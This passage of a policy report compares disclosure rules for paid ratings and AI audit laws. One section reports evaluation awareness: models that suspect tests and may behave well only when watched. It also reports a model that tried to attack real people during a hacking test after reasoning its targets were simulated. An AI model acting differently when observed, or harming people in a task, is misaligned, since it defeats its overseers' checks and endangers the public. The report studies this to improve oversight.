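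Published results are often impossible to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 per cent of the results, the report omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt. For 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Comparable results from different organisations differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold about half the time.

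Most of these omissions are probably neglect, since a developer gains little by leaving out a routine setting. But neglect also protects a developer that does choose its results selectively. If nearly every report is incomplete, a missing detail doesn't arouse suspicion, and the unravelling argument fails because it depends on that suspicion.

### When a model suspects a test

Even if a developer published every result for the exact version it released, the results could mislead, because some models recognise when they are being tested. AISI describes this "evaluation awareness" as a key problem for tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model that behaves well only when observed would pass. An AI model can change its behaviour from one conversation to the next, whereas a hospital can't improve its death rate just for the day of a Leapfrog survey.

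The most advanced models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this without being sure of it, and may behave just as well when it doesn't suspect a test. But if its behaviour does depend on suspicion, a test can miss almost all of what it does when it doesn't suspect one.

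Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspected none of 100 test tasks, it would almost certainly misbehave at least once. If it suspected a test 96 per cent of the time, only about four of the 100 tasks could reveal the problem, and there would be a 67 per cent chance that it misbehaved in none of the 100. The developer could then truthfully report a clean result from 100 tests.

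Readers therefore need to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. In November 2026 a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), criticised the Mythos 5.2 system card for leaving this unclear. Anthropic had looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this influence a choice. It found such signs in 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated audits, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers can tell from the card that the results need some correction, but they can't work out how much.

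The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cited an earlier figure from Anthropic, which found that in about 29 per cent of transcripts Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. The three percentages are based on different tests and definitions, so they can't show how fast awareness is growing. The institute concluded that testing before release is still necessary but that developers should rely more on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use.

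A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects good and bad results differently. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believes that nothing in the test is real. A developer that dismissed such a result because the model "knew it was a test" would be ignoring important evidence.

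Anthropic audited Mythos 5 before releasing it. After investigating this and similar incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Publishing every result of those audits would probably not have warned the public either.

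## Which disclosure rules have worked in other markets?

Laws that make businesses display every grade, good or bad, have done the most to stop selective advertising, and notices disclosing who pays the evaluator have probably done the least. Regulators, courts and medical journals have also tried public registers of planned tests, rules against shopping for credit ratings, and rules on what an advertisement must contain. Companies have found ways around all of these measures.

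### Telling readers who pays

In the United States, the duty to disclose payment comes from the endorsement guides of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. The guides explain how the FTC applies the general ban on deceptive advertising. A connection between an endorser and a seller must be disclosed if the audience wouldn't expect it and it could affect how much they trust the endorsement. A film star in a television commercial needs no disclosure, because viewers assume the star is being paid. Under the 2023 version, the disclosure can leave out the full details but must describe the connection well enough for readers to judge its importance.

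The guides are the FTC's interpretation of the law, so the agency still has to prove deception in each case. Its case is strong when payment changes the ranking. In 2020 the loan comparison site LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 after the FTC alleged that the site had sold lenders higher places in rankings it called objective.

San Francisco relied on the same guides against U.S. News but did not allege that any hospital had bought its rank. The San Francisco City Attorney's *U.S. News & World Report faces legal scrutiny over dubious hospital rankings* (2023) announced a letter demanding that the publisher disclose payments from hospitals and explain how it would correct biases in its method. The City Attorney issued two subpoenas in January 2024. U.S. News sued the day before they were due, arguing that the investigation violated its right to free speech. A federal judge dismissed the case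 that May, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Federal court dismisses U.S. News and World Report's baseless lawsuit* (2024), and the publisher had to reimburse some of the city's legal costs.

The two sides settled in April 2025, and the San Francisco City Attorney announced the terms that September. U.S. News had 30 days to state on its main hospital page and its ranking lists that it "may earn revenue from some hospitals", in a notice that links to a page describing how U.S. News can earn revenue from hospitals. U.S. News also published an opinion article by the City Attorney criticising its method.

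The announced terms don't require U.S. News to disclose which hospitals pay or how much, so a patient still can't tell what share of the rankings' income comes from hospitals. Many readers may also miss the notice, because it appears on the publisher's website while the badge appears on a hospital's billboard.

Even a clear notice can do harm. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of the coins in several jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jars more closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers were paid more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. The researchers disclosed the incentive for high guesses to only some of the guessers.

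| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the guessers more sceptical, but it also made the advisers exaggerate more. The advice rose by about $4, but the guessers increased their discount by less than $3. These guessers earned less than guessers who knew nothing of the conflict, and their advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have exaggerated more to compensate for the discount they expected, or because they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

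A hospital ranking gives its publisher less room to exaggerate, because the publisher applies a formula to thousands of hospitals and can't simply raise one hospital's score. The other half of the result probably does apply to rankings. Readers who learn of a conflict can't work out how much to discount the ranking, and a disclosure that the publisher "may earn revenue from some hospitals" doesn't help them do so.

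Disclosure rules may affect evaluators' behavior more than readers'. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest often did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. METR behaves similarly, taking no money from AI companies and advertising the fact. An evaluator that needs display fees to survive can't avoid the conflict.

### Hygiene ratings on restaurant doors

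Food hygiene ratings in England, Wales and Northern Ireland allow an unusually clean comparison between voluntary and compulsory display. Local councils inspect food businesses and rate their hygiene from 0 to 5, and all the ratings are on a public website. Wales has required businesses to display their ratings at the entrance since 2013 and Northern Ireland since 2016, but display is still voluntary in England.

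The Food Standards Agency, which runs the scheme with the councils, sent mystery shoppers to 1,336 businesses in late 2025.

| | England | Northern Ireland | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is display compulsory? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Businesses displaying a rating | 70% | 92% | 95% |
| Businesses rated 0 to 2 that displayed one | 1 of 20 | 4 of 6 | 16 of 19 |

In England, the decision to display depended heavily on the rating. There, 81 per cent of businesses rated 5 had a sticker up, compared with 51 per cent of those rated 4 and 29 per cent of those rated 3. Display hardly varied with the rating in the other two countries. One English business owner told the Food Standards Agency, "Because we only got a 3, we didn't display it." The same business had displayed its earlier rating of 5.

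Twenty low-rated businesses are too few to say much about, so the agency sent shoppers to another 413 in England. Only 71 displayed a sticker, and only one sticker showed the current rating. Most of the others showed a 4 or a 5. The agency checked its records and concluded that most of these were probably stickers from an earlier inspection that the owners had left up.

These figures give a rough idea of what a customer in England should infer from a door with no sticker. About 3 per cent of English food businesses have a rating of 2 or less. That is about 30 in every 1,000, of which five display a sticker. Across all 1,000 businesses, about 700 display a sticker and 300 do not.

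- With a sticker, about 5 in 700 are low-rated, or 0.7 per cent.
- Without one, about 25 in 300 are low-rated, or 8 per cent.

A missing sticker is therefore a real warning that the risk of a low rating is more than ten times as high. But 11 out of 12 businesses without a sticker have a rating of 3 or better, so a diner who followed the unravelling argument and assumed the worst would nearly always be wrong. When display is compulsory, diners can see the rating instead of guessing it.

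The scheme also shows why full publication may not be enough. Anyone can look up an English restaurant's rating for free, including a bad one, but a sticker at the restaurant reaches people while they are deciding where to eat. In a Food Standards Agency survey from the winter of 2024–25, 85 per cent of people who had heard of the scheme had come across it through a sticker at a business. A council officer in England told the agency that people still did not know they could look ratings up online.

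The Welsh and Northern Irish laws work less well online because they require businesses to display ratings only at the entrance. Of the Welsh businesses that took orders through their own website, Facebook or Instagram, 29 per cent displayed their rating on at least one of the three. In Northern Ireland, two of 48 did. A customer ordering dinner by phone screen is therefore in much the same position as a customer in England, where display is voluntary. So is anyone buying an AI product, because there is no entrance where a rating could be displayed.

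### Does compulsory display improve the kitchens?

The share of Welsh businesses with the top rating rose from 44 to 71 per cent in the first ten years of compulsory display, according to Scores on the Doors' *Wales celebrates 10 years of compulsory display*. But in the Food Standards Agency's 2025 survey, 77 per cent of English businesses had the top rating of 5, against 71 per cent of Welsh ones. We cannot attribute the Welsh improvement to compulsory display without knowing how fast English ratings rose over the same decade.

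The best-known evidence that displaying grades improves hygiene comes from Los Angeles County, but later research has weakened it. The county introduced grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores then rose and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illnesses. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the hospital data and found no convincing evidence that grading had reduced illness. It attributed the apparent fall to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the number of cases in southern California before grading began.

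The higher scores are also open to doubt. Once the cards were in use, scores bunched at 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Some restaurants may have cleaned up just enough, but inspectors may also have been reluctant to give a B over a single point. If so, compulsory display made grading more lenient, even though no restaurant was paying for its grade. The case for compulsory display rests on what customers get to see, because the evidence for that is much better than the evidence about hygiene.

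### Health Stars on the better cereals

Since 2014, food manufacturers in Australia and New Zealand have been able to print a voluntary Health Star Rating on the front of packaged food, from half a star for the least healthy products to five stars for the healthiest. In 2020, the ministers responsible for food set a target for 70 per cent of suitable products to carry the stars by November 2025, and said they would consider making the label compulsory if the target was missed.

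The threat had little effect. In the Health Star Rating system's final count (2026), 39 per cent of suitable products in Australia (10,764 of 27,939) and 36 per cent in New Zealand (6,834 of 19,021) carried the stars, up from 35 and 33 per cent a year earlier.

Most products that didn't display a nutrition star rating would have scored poorly. Keaney, Maganja and colleagues (2024), in *Selective industry adoption of a voluntary front-of-pack nutrition label*, examined 21,917 products on sale in Australian supermarkets in 2023. Where a packet had no stars, they calculated its rating from the other information on the label and estimated whatever was missing.

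| Rating earned | Products that displayed it |
|---|---|
| Half a star | 16% |
| 3 stars or fewer | 24% |
| 3.5 stars or more | 53% |
| 5 stars | 61% |

Products with the label averaged 3.4 stars, and products without it would have averaged 2.4. A shopper who assumed the unlabelled products were about as healthy as the labelled ones would have overrated them by one star on average.

Manufacturers often object to new labels because redesigning packets costs money. In *Voluntary versus mandatory food labels, Australia*, Jones, Maganja and colleagues (2024) tested whether this cost explains why many products lack the voluntary Health Star Rating. They compared it with the country-of-origin label, which Australia introduced at about the same time and required on most foods by July 2018. By 2023, 93 per cent of the products that needed the origin label had it. Half of the products eligible for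 both labels carried the new origin label but no stars. Their manufacturers had paid to change the packaging and chosen not to add the stars at the same time.

The cost and effort of working out a rating could still explain some of the gap, but they can't easily explain why five-star products carried the label almost four times as often as half-star ones. Voluntary labels have been no more widely used elsewhere. The review *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* found that voluntary labels that interpret a food's nutritional value appeared on less than 35 per cent of products, whatever their design. The one compulsory scheme in the review, Iran's traffic-light label, reached 80 per cent.

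Health Star Ratings are still voluntary. After the target was missed, the Food Ministers' Meeting (2026) voted by majority in February to ask the regulator, Food Standards Australia New Zealand (FSANZ), for a proposal to make them compulsory. FSANZ's *P1067 Health Star Rating system* sets out a second public consultation that runs until 23 December 2026. The draft would give manufacturers at least three years to change their labels and another two to sell old stock, so shoppers might not see stars on every packet until the 2030s. In its *FSANZ Call for Submissions 1P1067* (2026), the Australian Food and Grocery Council, an industry group, supports clear labels in principle but has reservations about a mandate.

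A mandate wouldn't teach people how to read the stars. The ratings compare similar foods, such as one breakfast cereal with another. The Health Star Rating system's *Consumer research* found that more than half the participants wrongly thought they could also use the stars to compare different kinds of food. People would have many more opportunities to make this mistake if every packet carried stars. Food Processing's *Food Ministers' Meeting in December* reports that ministers are planning an Australian publicity campaign about this for February to May 2027.

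### Registering a test before anyone knows the result

Requiring restaurants to display their inspection results works when the inspector already has a list of every restaurant. A similar rule can't work for a company's tests if nobody outside the company knows they took place. Drug trials had this problem, and the solution was to make researchers announce each trial before it began.

Suppose a useless drug has a one in 20 chance of looking effective in any single trial. A company that runs ten trials has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success, which it can publish while withholding the rest. If it has to enter every trial in a public register beforehand, readers can count the trials that never produced a paper. It also has to name the main outcome in the entry, such as deaths within a year, so the researchers can't pick whichever measure turned out best.

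The American government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, its register of clinical trials, in 2000. Many sponsors had little reason to use it until 2004, when a group of leading medical journals announced that they would not publish a new trial unless its sponsor had registered it before enrolling patients. A 2007 federal law then required sponsors to post the results of many trials, normally within a year of collecting the main data.

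*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured how much trial evidence had been hidden. Companies seeking approval for a drug had to file their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, whether or not they published them. The paper compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals had published.

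| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials in published papers, 48 (94 per cent) appeared successful. Among all the trials, published and unpublished, the FDA considered 51 per cent successful. The published papers made the drugs look about a third more effective than the data filed with the FDA did, although the drugs still beat a placebo in the complete data.

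These trials show both of the dangers that affect badges. Leaving 22 trials unpublished was selective display. In the 11 that contradicted the FDA, somebody changed the message, often by promoting a secondary result that looked better than the planned one.

Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported seven of the 15 trials that the FDA had not judged positive, compared with three of 36 in the earlier set. The published papers overstated the newer drugs' effect by about a fifth. Registration is a likely cause of the improvement, but the first study also embarrassed the industry, which could have changed how companies behaved.

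*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later. Researchers in the later trials had registered their main outcome in advance, so they could no longer choose it afterwards. It may also have become harder to improve on existing treatments, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

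Sponsors of clinical trials often fail to report results as the law requires. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 64 per cent of the trials, including 41 per cent on time. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, yet the FDA did not send its first formal notice of non-compliance until April 2021. Researchers could calculate these percentages only because the register listed the trials, and they cannot do the same for private tests of AI models, which have no such register.

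A sponsor can also register one outcome and publish another. The COMPare project, led by Goldacre, checked 67 trials in five top medical journals against their registered plans and found discrepancies in 58 that were serious enough to send a correction letter. The journals had promised to prevent this. A register makes the switch detectable, but someone has to compare the published paper with the registered plan.

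### Exposing the search for a better credit rating

A bond issuer that collects preliminary ratings and publishes the best is also hiding tests. In June 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then attorney general of New York, reached an agreement on mortgage-backed securities with the three big rating agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch. The agreement had two main remedies for shopping:

1. The agencies would charge for the preliminary review even if the bank then went elsewhere.
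2. Every quarter they would publish a list of the deals they had reviewed, so that investors could see when a bank had consulted an agency and not used it.

The review fee made shopping for ratings more expensive, but the agency still had a reason to please the bank. For example, an agency might charge $50,000 for the review and another $450,000 if the bank chooses it for the final rating, so 90% of the money would depend on the bank liking the result of the review. Bolton and colleagues proposed a stricter plan in which the bank pays the whole fee upfront.

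Disclosure helps investors separate issuers that shop from those that don't. In the earlier example of two honest agencies with errors of 10 points, the published score is on average 5 points too high for an issuer that shops and accurate for one that consults a single agency. If half of all issuers shop and investors can't tell which, the best they can do is deduct 2.5 points from every score. Issuers that shop are then still overrated by 2.5 points on average, and the others are underrated by 2.5. A public list of reviews lets investors deduct 5 points from only the issuers that shopped.

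The New York agreement's effect on ratings shopping is unknown. It covered only mortgage-backed securities from private issuers, and that market had almost collapsed by the time the agencies signed.

In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises American financial markets, proposed that companies using a credit rating to sell securities disclose any preliminary ratings they had obtained, but it did not adopt the rule. The European Union chose a weaker version. Its 2009 regulation required rating agencies to publish information on the complex securities that issuers submit for a first review, including those that never receive a final rating. A 2013 amendment extended this requirement to other borrowers and debts.

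The EU's list shows investors that a rating is missing, but not what it was. A sceptical investor can assume that an unused review was disappointing, though the issuer may have turned the agency down because of its price. An issuer can also stay off the list if it can predict the rating without asking. Before the financial crisis, banks could run some of the agencies' models themselves and adjust a deal until it passed. Karimov and colleagues still found signs of ratings shopping after the EU tightened its rules.

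### What a German advertisement has to say about a test

Most of these rules apply to the evaluator or to the complete set of results, but German courts have concentrated on the advertisement that carries the seal. Stiftung Warentest, a consumer foundation that the German government set up in 1964, has long tested products and now charges companies to use its logo. Competitors and consumer groups can sue misleading advertisers under the law on unfair competition, and the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has gradually settled what an advertisement with a test result must include.

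- **The result's place among the others.** In 1982 the court held that it was misleading to advertise the grade "good" for a product that had scored below the average in its test, unless the advertisement also revealed how many products had done better.
- **The source.** The advertisement has to say where the reader can find the test. In 2021 the court applied this to a shop whose brochure merely pictured a tin of paint with a Stiftung Warentest seal on it.
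- **The criteria.** In 2016 the court ruled on a hair-removal device with seals from a private testing company. Buyers were entitled to know what the company had tested, so the seller had to summarise the criteria or say where to find them.

The 1982 rule would change many American hospital advertisements. A hospital advertising an impressive-sounding award that most nearby hospitals had also won, as around Fort Lauderdale, would have to disclose that they had won it too. JD Power's licence has nearly the opposite effect, because it bars a winner from using the chart that shows how every rival did.

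In February 2023, a regional court in Munich ordered the publisher of the magazine *Focus* to stop licensing seals such as "Top Mediziner" (top doctor). *Focus* publishes lists of recommended doctors, and the publisher licensed the seals to listed doctors for about €2,000 a year. The court held that the seals misled patients into thinking the doctors had been objectively tested, when the selection relied partly on recommendations from colleagues and on patients' opinions. This was a first-instance ruling, but it shows that a court can treat a pay-to-display badge as deceptive even if nobody has paid for a place on the list.

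Source references only help if people follow them. Small print under a seal sends readers to a magazine or website, just as diners can find an English restaurant's rating with one search. The reference probably does more good when a competitor's lawyer follows it, reads the test and sues if the seller has misused it.

### The EU's new limits on sustainability labels

From 27 September 2026, an EU directive of 2024 has restricted the labels that companies may use to promote a product's environmental or social qualities. The European Commission had counted 230 such labels in the EU and found that about half had weak verification or none. A company may now display a sustainability label only if a public authority established it or if it belongs to a certification scheme that meets certain conditions:

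- The scheme has to publish its requirements and accept any company that can meet them, on fair terms.
- Its owner has to consult experts and affected groups about the requirements.
- It has to suspend or withdraw the label when a company stops complying.
- A third party has to check compliance, and this party must be competent and independent of both the scheme's owner and the company that displays the label.

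The last condition would prevent a single company from writing the standard, testing the product and selling the label. AIUC has most of these roles in certifying AI agents, though the directive would apply to its certificate only if AIUC or its clients promoted it as a sign of environmental or social merit.

Under the directive, a company can still pay for its assessment and label, and choose among competing schemes. The directive does not require schemes to publish the names of applicants that failed. A manufacturer that tries three schemes and passes one may display that label without disclosing that it failed the other two.

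Another clause bars companies from making an environmental claim about a whole product or business if the claim is true of only one part. For example, a company may not call a shirt recycled if only its collar is. Microsoft's headline about products that "achieve" a management-system certificate has the same fault, but the clause does not cover it because the claim is not environmental.

The directive has been in force for only a few months, and its effect will depend on how vigorously each country enforces it. It should at least reduce the number of labels that companies have invented for themselves.

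### Which danger each rule addresses

Most of these rules govern what the public sees and do little to correct a grade that payment has already biased. A restaurant in Cardiff has to display the inspector's rating even if it is too generous. The Gujarat experiment corrected biased grades by changing how auditors were assigned and paid and by re-checking their readings, not through disclosure rules.

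| Rule | Does it correct a bent grade? | Does it correct selective display? |
|---|---|---|
| General notice that rated parties pay | No, though it may lead an evaluator to avoid the conflict | No |
| Compulsory display of every grade | No, and it may make inspectors more lenient | Yes, wherever the law requires display and someone removes old grades |
| Registration before testing, with results afterwards | Partly, because outsiders can detect a changed outcome | Yes, if sponsors comply |
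| Fee for a preliminary credit review | Partly, because a rejected agency still earns something | No, though it makes shopping more expensive |
| Public list of preliminary reviews | No | Partly, because it reveals that a rating is missing but not what it was |
| Source, criteria and relative position in the advertisement | No | Partly, for the test it cites but not for tests it leaves out |
| Independent checks behind a label | Partly, because the checker has no stake in the label's sales | No |

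## What do AI laws and bills require of auditors and of safety claims?

Illinois has passed the first state law that requires AI developers to hire independent auditors. The law bans audit fees that depend on the result, so an auditor can't charge only for a pass. It is less clear whether the law stops an auditor from charging a flat fee and then selling the developer a licence to advertise the pass.

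The law, SB 315, passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already regulated large AI developers, but neither state requires an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Their laws require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate".

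### What an Illinois auditor has to check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

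From the same date, each of these developers must hire an auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law that covers frameworks, reports on new models and truthful statements about risk. The law sets no maximum level of risk, so the auditor doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. For example, a framework might let senior managers approve a model that did badly on a biological weapons test if they record their reasons. A developer whose managers did so could pass the audit. In this respect, an Illinois audit is more like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit than a product test.

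The auditor's report will be much more detailed than an ISO certificate. It must describe and explain any material departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls, set out the audit's methods and name the people who carried it out. The lead auditor must sign it.

Developers must show auditors whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but they can make auditors read on the premises and restrict their notes. Auditors will also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. The law protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, a manager or certain colleagues, but it doesn't list the outside auditor. An employee who volunteered a concern to the auditor would have to find protection elsewhere, perhaps in the state's general whistleblower law.

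Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety, but it won't license or accredit them. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported a broad expectation that developers could use the four biggest accounting firms, and said they might turn to research organisations such as METR. The law allows but doesn't require developers to pay their auditors, so METR might be able to do the work without giving up its rule against taking AI companies' money.

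### The rules on money and publication

Under SB 315, a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, a term the law does not define. The developer may pay the auditor but "shall not condition any payment or the amount of any payment" on the audit's results.

The developer still chooses the auditor, negotiates the price and can hire someone else the following year. Illinois has adopted none of the main parts of the Gujarat reform, such as random assignment or surprise re-checks. It also has no limit on how many years an auditor can serve the same client, which Gujarat had even before the reform.

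The publication rule is stronger. Within 30 days of receiving the report, whether it is good or bad, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy of the report on its website, and send the copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer therefore can't advertise a pass one year and stay silent about a failure the next, as the owner of an English restaurant can.

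But the developer writes the summary. It can also redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must describe and justify what it removes. The 30 days begin only when the developer receives the report, so if an audit were going badly, the developer could end the contract before the report was finished and hire another firm. The law requires an audit each year but doesn't require the developer to disclose that it changed auditors partway through.

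Developers must also publish a report with each new model. A large developer's report must summarise every assessment of catastrophic risk carried out under its framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. This rule forbids large developers from leaving out an unfavourable assessment, but they can still leave out tests that their framework doesn't cover.

### What happened when New York employers decided for themselves

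New York City has tried making companies publish audits of AI, but few have done so. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use automated tools to choose among candidates for jobs or promotions. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and in practice each employer decides whether its own tool does.

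For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits, from fewer than 5 per cent of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates. They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer without an audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover it, or might have ignored the law. Job applicants can't tell which explanation is true, just as a patient can't tell why a hospital displays no badge.

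In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

SB 315 should be harder to avoid because its thresholds are numbers. Outsiders can't easily measure how much computing power a company has used, but they often have a good idea whether its revenue exceeds $500 million. From January 2027, every large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement with the Illinois state agency, which must publish the names of those that have filed. From 2028, anyone will be able to compare that list with the audits on developers' websites. A developer could still stay off the list by not filing, at the risk of a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of that size.

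### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of evaluator

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would establish a similar audit nationwide and add a tougher assessment for the biggest developers. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July with sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. The bill has not advanced since then.

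The bill would count developers as "large" if they had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Each would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The bill copies Illinois's bans on contingent fees and financial interests almost word for word, along with the 30 days for publication. It improves on Illinois's rules by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer couldn't pass by following a very weak one.

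"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree. Issuers of mortgage securities had more to gain from shopping for ratings as honest opinions diverged, and developers could likewise gain from shopping for an IVO.

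An IVO would report at least every six months, in these steps:

1. It sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will correct any problems.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether those corrections are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and separately sends the government an account of the main findings and the IVO's opinion.

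Because the developer and the government receive the finished report at the same time, the developer can't persuade the IVO to soften it before the government sees it. The developer could still argue with the IVO during drafting, as banks did with credit rating analysts.

Unlike SB 315, the bill also provides a way to challenge redactions. If the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a developer has removed too much, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review the redaction and may read the full report in private. Customers and journalists can't start a challenge themselves.

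If an IVO concludes that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, it must inform the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days. But the duty to publish covers only regular reports, not supplementary ones like this. The public could go on reading a favourable assessment for months after the IVO had withdrawn it, much as diners in England read out-of-date hygiene stickers.

The ban on contingent fees doesn't cover IVOs either, because it appears only in the part of the bill on compliance audits. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs within 180 days, including rules on reporting their "funding sources and revenue generation". An applicant would have to show its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, although critics doubt that an IVO paid by developers can be independent.

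An IVO would have a strong reason not to be lenient, because it would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so it would rarely have to pay for its mistakes. AIUC, by contrast, argues that its insurance makes it pay for its own mistakes.

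The bill could stop the Illinois audits before they begin, because it would bar states from enforcing laws that impose new substantive duties on AI developers, such as outside audits of catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 315 among the laws this clause targets. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor quoted in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, defends the bill as a set of "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards".

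### Voluntary verification in Connecticut and California

Connecticut's scheme is the closest of these to a badge programme. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), enacted in May, the state will approve up to five IVOs for a trial from July 2027 to June 2030. Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, describes the scheme as voluntary. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reported that companies will be able to earn "seals of approval".

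Each IVO proposes the risks it will check for, the level of risk it considers acceptable and how it will measure whether verified models stay within that level. It needs policies to avoid conflicts of interest, but the law doesn't prohibit contingent fees or display fees. Companies must take part "in a manner that is transparent to the public", which could mean publishing every result or much less. The state's agreement with each IVO may settle whether those fees are allowed and what must be published. Each IVO must also have a procedure for reassessing a verified model after the company makes a material change to it and, if necessary, suspending the verification.

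A verified company that is sued over an injury or damaged property can also offer the verification as evidence, provided the harm falls within what the IVO checked. It can't use the verification against the state attorney general, and it loses this legal benefit if it misled the IVO, acted recklessly or failed to make the corrections the IVO required. The benefit gives a company a reason to want a pass even if its customers never notice the seal, just as banks wanted high bond ratings because regulators rewarded them.

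The first version of California's SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harms caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Such a certificate could be worth more than any advertisement. By January 2026, the bill proposed a state commission on AI standards, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which lists Fathom as the bill's source.

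SB 813 became law after further changes. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records final votes of 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate on 30 August, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) dates the governor's approval to 9 September. The enacted version still has the subject "independent verification organizations".

| Scheme | What the evaluator judges | Ban on contingent fees | Where the result goes |
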